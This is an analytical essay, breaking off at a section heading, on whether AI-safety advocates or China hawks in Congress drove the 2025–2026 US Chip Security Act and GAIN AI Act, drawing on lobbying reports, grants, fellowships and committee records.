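# Safety Advocates, China Hawks and the Origins of the US Chip Security Bills

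## The two bills and the groups that backed them

Members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to control where advanced American AI chips go. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that an exported chip is where its export license allows it to be. The GAIN AI Act would let American customers buy advanced chips before a seller could ship them to China and certain other countries. Supporters tried to attach both to the yearly defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026, but Congress passed that bill without them. The Chip Security Act returned in 2026 as a candidate for the fiscal 2027 bill, and by early December it was close to being included.

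Some backers of the bills fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while others want to keep China from matching the United States in technology and military power. Because both groups asked for much the same things, it is hard to tell whether the people worried about catastrophe changed the bills or joined a campaign that would have had the same outcome without them.

### AI chips and export licenses

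An AI chip is a high-end processor, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 or Blackwell, that companies use to train and run large AI models. A big data center links many thousands of them. They are scarce because few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them, and each needs fast memory that only a handful of suppliers produce. New factories take years to build, so buyers have to wait when demand jumps. The shortage is worse in China because its own chips are weaker. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes an estimate by the former US official Chris McGuire that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

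US export controls require companies to get a government license before sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes how the government handles license applications. BIS screens the parties against its watch lists. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through a dispute process, and BIS records the final decision. BIS may also check on the foreign buyer before granting the license or after the goods have shipped.

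An exporter applying to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance under case-by-case review. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include a certificate that the sale will not delay American orders and a cap on shipments to China at half of what the exporter ships to users in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and the law did not require BIS to seek public comment first. An administration can therefore loosen chip controls about as quickly as it can tighten them, which gives anyone who wants strict controls a reason to seek a statute.

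Limited enforcement capacity gives the groups another reason to back the bills. GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but more than half of the new ones went to an office that deals with technology supply chains rather than export controls. Licensing positions rose only from 217 to 218. Enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247, but those staff police every controlled product in every country, not only chips. The situation did not obviously improve afterwards. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, a law firm review, describes heavy staff turnover and slower license processing. Exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also complained of longer waits. BIS does not have the staff to inspect every rack of servers in Malaysia, which is partly why a chip that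 reports its own location is attractive.

### What the bills would do

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) on May 8, 2025. Six Republican and three Democratic senators sponsor the bill, according to the tracking service BillTrack50. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a House version (H.R. 3447) on May 15, joined by three more members from each party. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips before they go abroad. Any method of confirming that a chip is where its license says it should be would qualify. License holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been moved, sent to a different user or tampered with.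 Commerce and the Defense Department would then study further security features, which Commerce could later require. The text also raises the possibility that, if the checks work, the United States could relax its controls and ship more chips to friendly countries. In *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), Cotton likewise spoke of expanding access to American technology as well as guarding it.

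The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act was part of the defense bill that the Senate passed in early October 2025 but not of the House version, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, then introduced it as a separate House bill (H.R. 5885) on October 31, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3150 on November 6. Banks's cosponsors were Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons and Republicans Cotton and Dave McCormick. The Senate text (U.S. Congress, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025) requires a company that wants a license to sell advanced data-center chips to a "country of concern" to certify that American buyers had the first chance to purchase them and that it has no backlog of American orders. BIS must refuse the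 license if the company does not certify this. There are about two dozen countries of concern, including China, and most are under a US arms embargo. Banks called the measure an "America-First right of first refusal" in *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025).

### How the defense bill takes in other measures

Few bills of this kind get a vote of their own. Their sponsors usually try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes military spending, because Congress is sure to pass it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row with a defense authorization. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, passed as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019. Attaching a measure to the NDAA also makes it hard for a president to veto. Darrell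 West of the Brookings Institution made that argument about the chip bills in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), saying that President Trump will have to sign almost anything that comes with the defense money because he wants that money.

The House and the Senate each write their own version of the bill. In both chambers, the Armed Services Committee drafts the bill and votes on changes to it, and this is the first stage at which other committees can influence it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over export controls. When a member of the House Armed Services Committee wants to add a measure under another committee's jurisdiction, the member usually needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. The chair can stop the measure at this stage by refusing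 to write the letter.

House members can also try to amend the defense bill on the floor. They file their amendments with the Rules Committee, and a special rule then determines which ones the House will consider. The rule may allow hundreds of amendments and have the House vote on many of them in batches. Huizenga filed a version of the Chip Security Act this way in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House passed its defense bill on September 10 by 231 votes to 196, and Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) noted that the bill included neither the Chip Security Act nor the GAIN AI Act.

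Senate debate usually runs on agreements that require every senator's consent, and ending debate without one generally takes 60 votes. Leaders therefore like to gather widely acceptable changes into a manager's amendment, a package that the committee's leaders add to the bill on the floor. A measure in the package avoids a separate floor fight. In July 2026 the package included the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks. It also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to countries of concern, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

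Both chambers must then pass identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee of members from each chamber negotiates that text, and the House and Senate then vote on it but cannot amend it. Sometimes the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees skip the conference and settle the text among themselves. For fiscal 2022, they put their agreement into an unrelated bill that the Senate had already passed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Either way, a provision that one chamber approved can be dropped at this stage without a public vote. A joint statement by the negotiators lists what they dropped, but not who objected. The GAIN AI Act entered these talks in 2025 with the Senate's support and was dropped.

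Chairs of other committees can also keep measures out of the defense bill. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs Senate Banking, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package still needed. If that is right, Scott could still have kept the bills out after House and Senate leaders had agreed.

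### Safety advocates and China hawks

The bills' supporters are best sorted by main motive. Safety advocates are people and groups who work on AI policy mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. Examples are the Center for AI Safety, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their interest in chips comes from compute governance, the idea of using control over chips and data centers to steer or monitor AI development. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so they are easier to track than algorithms, which can be emailed across borders. A government that knows where the chips are has some hope of knowing who could train a dangerous model.

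China hawks are lawmakers, staff and policy groups who want to limit China's access to advanced technology, mainly because of national security and rivalry with China. They include Cotton, Banks and Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, Moolenaar said that smuggled technology helps China's military and its surveillance of its own people. The release links the problem to the Select Committee's report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. FDD Action endorsed the bill, saying that America is in "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party".

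Public statements do not reliably show which group someone belongs to, because a safety advocate who wants a Republican senator's vote will naturally talk about China. Press coverage does not always make it clear either. Marketplace quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, as seeing up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. It described his organization only as "a nonprofit advocacy group", so listeners would not have learned that it campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

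Some people and institutions belong to both groups. Jason Matheny worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and also ran a research agency for the US intelligence services. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose studies of China's chip industry became standard reading for export-control officials. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, provided most of the center's starting money, $55 million. A paper from the center could count as safety advocacy because of the donor's motive or as China policy because of its subject, and the analyst who wrote it may have cared about both.

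The same goes for members of Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and an original sponsor of the House bill, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Foster, a physicist, said he wanted to keep powerful AI "from getting into the wrong hands", a concern that fits the views of both safety advocates and China hawks. The two views are compatible, since someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason to worry about a rival government getting it.

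The two groups can be told apart where their aims differ. Safety advocates may want to monitor chips inside the United States, which is of little use to China hawks, and may also hope for an agreement with Beijing to limit AI, which many hawks would distrust. These bills mostly contain only what both groups want, so a supporter's motives have to be inferred from what they worked on before, who paid for that work and what else they asked for.

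Other supporters fit neither description. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, had clear commercial reasons to back the GAIN AI Act in 2025. They buy enormous numbers of chips, so a rule that puts American buyers first helps them. The November text would also have freed "trusted" American companies from certain license requirements when they put chips in their own data centers abroad, outside the countries of concern. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that a group of companies wrote a letter in June 2026 supporting the Chip Security Act and disputing some industry groups' claim that it would hurt American sales. Anthropic, the AI developer, is even harder to categorize. It has argued publicly for strict chip controls, presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety, and competes with Chinese developers for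 customers.

### Four things a group can change

A group can influence whether Congress takes up a topic, what a bill contains, when it moves and whether it passes, and safety advocates may have had more influence on some of these than on others. In each case, the relevant measure is counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the group not acted. An endorsement letter or a meeting with staff shows that a group took part, but not that it changed the outcome.

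Congress would probably have learned about chip smuggling without any nonprofit's involvement, since prosecutors and reporters were investigating it. But smuggling has many possible remedies, from more BIS agents to heavier fines, and somebody had to suggest checking the location of the chips themselves. Dated papers and testimony can show who suggested this and how early.

Influence on the bills' text is harder to trace. The Senate's Chip Security Act requires Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what kind of computing a chip is doing. A lawmaker who only wants to stop smuggling needs to know where the chip is, not what it is calculating, so an outside adviser may have suggested the phrase. This is far from proof, because an official worried about Chinese weapons design could want the same information.

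The timing of legislation often depends on events that advocates don't control. In November 2026 lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress had become more likely to act after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Neither group could have planned for that, but a group can have a finished bill and willing sponsors ready when such a moment comes. By then the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for eighteen months.

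Whether a bill passes depends on the negotiators from the Armed Services Committees, party leaders, the chairs of Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, and the president. Outside groups can supply them with arguments and political cover. So can Nvidia, which has far more money to spend on doing so than any AI safety nonprofit.

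## The case that safety advocates changed the bills

The argument that safety advocates changed the chip bills starts from a shortage of technical expertise in Congress. Few congressional offices employ anyone who knows whether a chip could report its own location, or how to answer objections from Nvidia's engineers. Donors worried about AI risk have spent years paying for such experts, first at think tanks, then on congressional staffs and more recently in lobbying firms. On this view, the China hawks already wanted to keep chips out of China, and the advocates gave them specific measures that the hawks would otherwise have found later or not at all.

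### What the advocates claim

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies AI risks and chip smuggling, has made the most specific claim of influence. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) wrote that its team "helped advance real legislative impact." It said that the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on location verification, and that the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act incorporated its proposal for a BIS whistleblower program. It also said that the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, reflected its recommendations on location verification. IAPS did not claim to have drafted any of these texts, and it did not mention the GAIN AI Act.

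That wording would be accurate whether IAPS researchers met with Cotton's staff or a staffer found the report online. IAPS did not claim that it was the only source of the idea, or that Cotton would have written a different bill without its research. The review ends with an appeal for donations, so IAPS had reason to present its year favorably. Still, the claim deserves more weight than a general boast, because IAPS pointed to one feature of one bill and its researchers had worked out a technical design for that feature.

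IAPS researchers also helped to defend the bill once it existed. Critics argued that 180 days was too short a deadline, because major changes to chip design take two or three years, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cited an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. IAPS researchers put the firmware update at less than $1 million, plus 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each a year. The servers would therefore cost at most about $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, added that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary encryption key. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher, as the article disclosed.) Such numbers would help a sponsor answer industry lobbyists, although the article does not show that any sponsor used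 them.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has claimed much less. It endorsed the Chip Security Act on March 2, 2026, almost ten months after Cotton introduced the Senate version. In the endorsement, it praised Huizenga, Moolenaar, Lieu and other House members for their leadership and took no credit for the bill. The Action Fund had supported stronger enforcement of chip export controls, including a public-private foundation to help BIS, since at least the spring of 2025. It published an explainer in September 2025 and a rebuttal of Nvidia's objections that December.

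At least in its explainer, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund took its arguments from the China hawks. The explainer opens with a quotation from Cotton, then covers Chinese hypersonic missiles, the surveillance of Uyghurs and the AI race with Beijing. It contains no warning about losing control of advanced AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, campaigned for both bills. In September 2025 it wrote to Congress urging it to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defense bill. But the success stories in ARI's *Advocacy with an Impact* (2025) include neither chip bill. ARI lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against AI-generated sexual images, and the defeat of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike. ARI writes that the ban would probably have passed without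 its work and that of other groups.

ARI's silence on chips proves little, since neither chip bill had become law and a group has no reason to list an unfinished campaign among its wins. But ARI also claimed little credit later. After the Senate's package included the Chip Security Act in July 2026, ARI's Giovanni Rocco wrote only that ARI had endorsed the bill, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

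### The accusations from Nvidia and David Sacks

Opponents have given the advocates far more credit. Nvidia began doing so in early September 2025, when the GAIN AI Act appeared in the Senate's defense bill. On September 4, Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) printed a statement in which the company accused "pundits" of "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" and attacked a policy "based on doomer science fiction". A "doomer" here is someone who expects AI to end in disaster.

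The policy in question was the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to much of the world, which the Trump administration had withdrawn. But Nvidia sent the statement in response to coverage of the GAIN AI Act, and the headline applied the phrase to the new bill. Nvidia encouraged this connection by arguing, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*, that both measures could make the United States less competitive.

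Five days later The New York Times (2025) reported that Nvidia was running an unusual lobbying campaign along these lines, telling Washington that the Republicans' proposed rules were a product of left-wing paranoia spread by AI doomers. The claim shocked Republicans who supported the rules. Banks had just gone on Steve Bannon's podcast to defend his "America First amendment". According to the newspaper, Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

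Nvidia did not name any pundit, organization or donor in its statement, or point to a line of the bill that any of them had written. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that Huang was still warning policymakers against "science fiction" fears in July 2026, though by then he was complaining about AI policy in general.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, offered more evidence, but it concerned public distrust of AI rather than chips. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed this distrust on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, above all Facebook co-founder Dustin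 Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, but also including Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Roytburg's account gives no figure for lobbying and does not mention the chip bills. The poll doesn't support the case either, since Chinese and American attitudes to technology could differ for many reasons. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement behind much of this giving, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than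 its critics suggest.

Sacks has a point about the concentration of money. ARI's website lists Open Philanthropy as a donor, as do the records of several other groups in this story. But Sacks also took a side in the chip dispute, backing Huang on exports and opposing the AI Overwatch Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

Nvidia's and Sacks's statements do not independently confirm what IAPS wrote about itself. IAPS attracts donors by appearing influential, and Nvidia benefits if Republican senators see a China measure as the advocates' project rather than their own. Each would have reason to exaggerate the advocates' role, whether it was large or small. IAPS also took credit for part of the Chip Security Act, while Nvidia's September campaign targeted a different bill, the GAIN AI Act.

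### The Horizon fellows

The personnel record is better evidence, because reporters could check who worked where and who paid them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits this arrangement. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023.

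Horizon received a further $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy technology donors, gave millions more. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize catastrophic AI risk. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Center's founder, Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

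Horizon placed fellows with both parties. The Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, with others at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. Think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation also had fellows. In 2023, the three senators leading on AI legislation for Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow, as did the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

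Some of these offices played down the fellows' role in AI policy. Senator Todd Young's office told Politico that its fellow had "limited involvement" in it. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said one fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and that the committee had then hired the fellow full-time.

Two fellows dealt directly with export controls. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls", according to Horizon's profile. The other, a data scientist at BIS, studied whether export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology, a subject closer to safety advocates' usual concerns than to China hawks'. Both fellows were well placed to influence chip policy, and both received offers to continue in government. But the Examiner did not connect either of them to the Chip Security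 Act.

The closest link to a bill is a Horizon fellow hosted by Banks's office. During the fellowship, the office worked with Elizabeth Warren's staff on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China and its alleged exploitation of gaps in the export controls. Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The Examiner asked the office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no response. Its article does not establish whether the fellow worked on the bill or was still in the office when it was drafted.

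Horizon told the Examiner that it helps policymakers find technical talent, that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", and that host offices direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Politico in 2023 that the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

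Politico's investigation found a document that is in tension with this. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said it wanted ideological diversity, and it did not require any particular worldview. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to fellows working on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. His objection does not depend on whether a fellow changed a bill.

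A fellow could influence a bill without instructions from a donor. Zwetsloot said that government offices need their own experts to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying". If nobody else in a senator's office understood chip supply, a fellow could have turned the senator's irritation with Nvidia into a workable bill. This is a guess, and the same facts fit a senator who had already decided to act against Nvidia and gave the research to whoever was available.

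Earlier appointments support the broader argument that people from institutions with safety funding helped create the export controls that the Chip Security Act would enforce. Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown center, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). By 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted the center $97 million. Semafor later described Buchanan as one of the "key architects" of Biden's chip restrictions. Matheny then ran RAND, which was also funded by Open Philanthropy, and told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls".

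The Examiner conceded that such ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's aims, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that the work had been about keeping the United States ahead of China in AI and making the technology safe, an answer that either a China hawk or a safety advocate could have given.

### Grants and lobbying filings

Open Philanthropy also funded work on chip enforcement. On May 28, 2025, less than three weeks after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) announced an Institute for Security and Technology project on why companies fail to comply with chip controls and how agencies could enforce them better. The announcement does not mention the bill. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had also given the Center for AI Safety $5.2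 million in late 2022. The Action Fund registered to lobby in September 2023. The records of the grant and the registration do not mention chip legislation, which did not yet exist in its present form.

The bills appear by name in the quarterly reports that lobbyists must file. Allegiance Strategies, a small Virginia firm, lobbies for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that its filings describe as advocating AI safety and biosecurity. The firm listed the House and Senate versions of the Chip Security Act in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June 2025, when sponsors introduced them, and again in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026.

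Allegiance Strategies (2025) reported $30,000 in income from this client for July to September 2025, covering more than twenty measures. Most of these, including the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023, had expired with the previous Congress in January 2025. The firm had evidently carried the list over from earlier reports, so a bill's presence on it is poor evidence of how hard anyone lobbied for that bill.

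The American Security Fund made a public case for location verification in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a joint report with GeoComply. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The Chip Security Act already had 33 House sponsors when the report came out.

Steinhauser's group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, lobbied for both measures. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for October to December 2025 lists the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the defense bill. Steinhauser was one of three lobbyists on the account. Another, Riki Parikh, had worked for the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet. The GAIN AI Act was in the Senate's defense bill before that quarter began, so this lobbying could only have helped keep it there.

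A filing from July 2026 explicitly connects the bills to catastrophic risk. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among the subjects of trade lobbying, along with the Chip Security Act, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Seven lobbyists, including two former members of Congress, worked on these issues. People who feared catastrophe were therefore paying for lobbying on the Chip Security Act by its second year, but others had already written and introduced it.

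Other safety-minded groups had different priorities when the bill first appeared. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI policy group, signed a *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the spring quarter of 2025. It lists work on the defense bill concerning a military program on AI reliability and safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, but does not mention the Chip Security Act.

Lobbyists do not have to disclose the dates of their meetings or any bill language they suggest. Allegiance's report for the spring of 2025 covers the five weeks before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and the weeks after, so it does not show whether the firm spoke to Senate staff while they were writing the bill or only after Cotton introduced it.

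## The case that China hawks and export officials were already driving the bills

The China hawks had their own reasons to want the chip bills. Several sponsors had spent years trying to keep American technology from Beijing, BIS had restricted AI chips since 2022, and by early 2025 smugglers were plainly getting around the restrictions. On this view, a bill to track exported chips was the obvious next step. Safety advocates supplied endorsements and cost estimates for a measure that powerful members of Congress already wanted.

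### Chip controls before 2025

Senator Tom Cotton's record is the best evidence for this view. In February 2021, his office published a strategy for economic conflict with Beijing. *Beat China* called for a ban on selling cutting-edge chips to any Chinese entity, including foreign chips whose makers used American software or technology. This was twenty months before BIS imposed broad controls on AI chips and more than four years before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. He also attacked a "China Lobby" of Western companies that profit from trade with China, so he already had reason to distrust Nvidia's objections without a safety group's influence.

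The first Trump administration had already begun restricting Chinese companies' access to American chip technology. In August 2020 the Commerce Department barred Huawei from getting chips made with American technology unless the seller had a license. That autumn it restricted sales to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. Cotton's staff wanted broader rules because Chinese buyers could get around these.

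In October 2022, under President Biden, BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. Within a month, Nvidia had developed a modified chip that met the new limits and, according to analysts, was nearly as powerful as its best product. BIS extended the controls to such chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then sold Chinese customers a weaker chip, the H20.

Many security officials already shared the hawks' outlook. In 2022 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described a camp of "restrictionists" who saw technology ties with China as a zero-sum contest favoring Beijing. Carnegie counted China hawks, many national security officials and some human rights defenders among them.

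The controls also made smuggling profitable. According to Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, tens of thousands of restricted chips were being smuggled each year. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations of an even larger leak, in which Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Location checks on Nvidia's exports would not have stopped that, because those chips were not smuggled out of an American company's supply chain, but the checks could help with Nvidia servers that a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia sent on to China.

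### The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot drew worldwide attention because it rivaled American systems and had reportedly cost far less to build. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, led the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. On January 30 they asked the president's national security adviser to consider export controls on the chips DeepSeek depended on, and to tighten controls on shipments through risky third countries, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

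On April 16, the House Select Committee on China released its investigation of DeepSeek and demanded that Nvidia answer questions about its chips (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee recommended that BIS require on-chip location verification as a condition of export licenses, to stop chips from reaching China through countries with a high risk of diversion. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act 22 days later, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi helped lead the House version the following week.

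Three weeks is a short time to draft a bill with definitions, deadlines and reporting duties, so Cotton's staff had probably started before the committee published. Both offices may have been using ideas already circulating in Washington that spring.

The committee also asked for more money for BIS, controls on the H20, and rewards for whistleblowers who report export violations. IAPS later said it had contributed two ideas to bills, location verification and whistleblower rewards, and both appear in this document from two of the most prominent China hawks in Congress. Either the hawks had arrived at these ideas independently or the committee's staff had been reading IAPS, and the footnotes don't show which. They cite company filings, news stories and the research firm SemiAnalysis, and none of them is attached to the recommendations.

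Another set of recommendations suggests that the committee had some contact with people who think about extremely powerful AI. The committee wanted security agencies to monitor China's progress toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and to make contingency plans for it. Safety advocates have long worried about such systems, but the committee feared that an adversary would use one to gain a decisive military advantage. It did not discuss the possibility that developers might lose control of their own systems.

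The committee's evidence of smuggling was mixed. It cited an estimate that DeepSeek had access to 60,000 Nvidia chips, but half of those were H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the Commerce Department restricted them that month. The law firm Mintz (2025) called these the first such restrictions of the new administration. The committee had stronger evidence from Singapore, where police had raided 22 locations and prosecutors had charged three people in a case that news reports linked to Nvidia chips.

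### What the sponsors wanted before 2025

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, two leading China hawks, already supported government controls on chips weeks before the alarm about DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Express Support and Call For Redlines* (2025) describes a letter they sent to the Commerce Secretary on January 2, 2025. In it they supported the coming AI Diffusion Rule and asked for strict limits on dealings with companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Nvidia later blamed the rule on "doomer science fiction", but the two had backed it before the government published it.

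Moolenaar was also willing to challenge a president of his own party over chip sales. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in July 2025, he objected that the chips could help China's military and AI companies, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). It is therefore hard to believe that he had to learn from a nonprofit that the sales mattered.

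Cotton kept working on diversion after he introduced his bill. On October 30, 2025, he urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to work with companies on "anti-diversion technology" to stop smuggling through Malaysia (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick could have started this work without waiting for Congress.

The evidence on Banks is thinner. He had served on the Select Committee as a House member in 2023 and 2024, so he came to the Senate familiar with its concerns. But he did not cosponsor the Chip Security Act until September 11, 2025, four months after Cotton introduced it, according to Congress's list of sponsors. His interest in China also does not explain why the GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority, when he could have proposed a simple ban on sales.

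Huizenga's earlier record supports the hawks' case less than any other sponsor's, because he had worked mainly on financial regulation. But in 2025 he chaired the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that questioned BIS about its budget, which made him a natural sponsor for an export-control bill. The Select Committee can hold hearings and publish recommendations but cannot advance legislation, so Moolenaar needed allies on a committee that could. The other original sponsors included Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

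Cotton, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi would very likely have supported some new restriction on chips in 2025 whatever the safety advocates did. Their records explain less about why Congress ended up with a bill on location verification. In *Beat China*, Cotton's staff devoted a chapter to semiconductors and proposed export bans, factory subsidies and a trading bloc of allied chipmakers, but no way to find a chip after its sale.

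### How officials responded to smuggling

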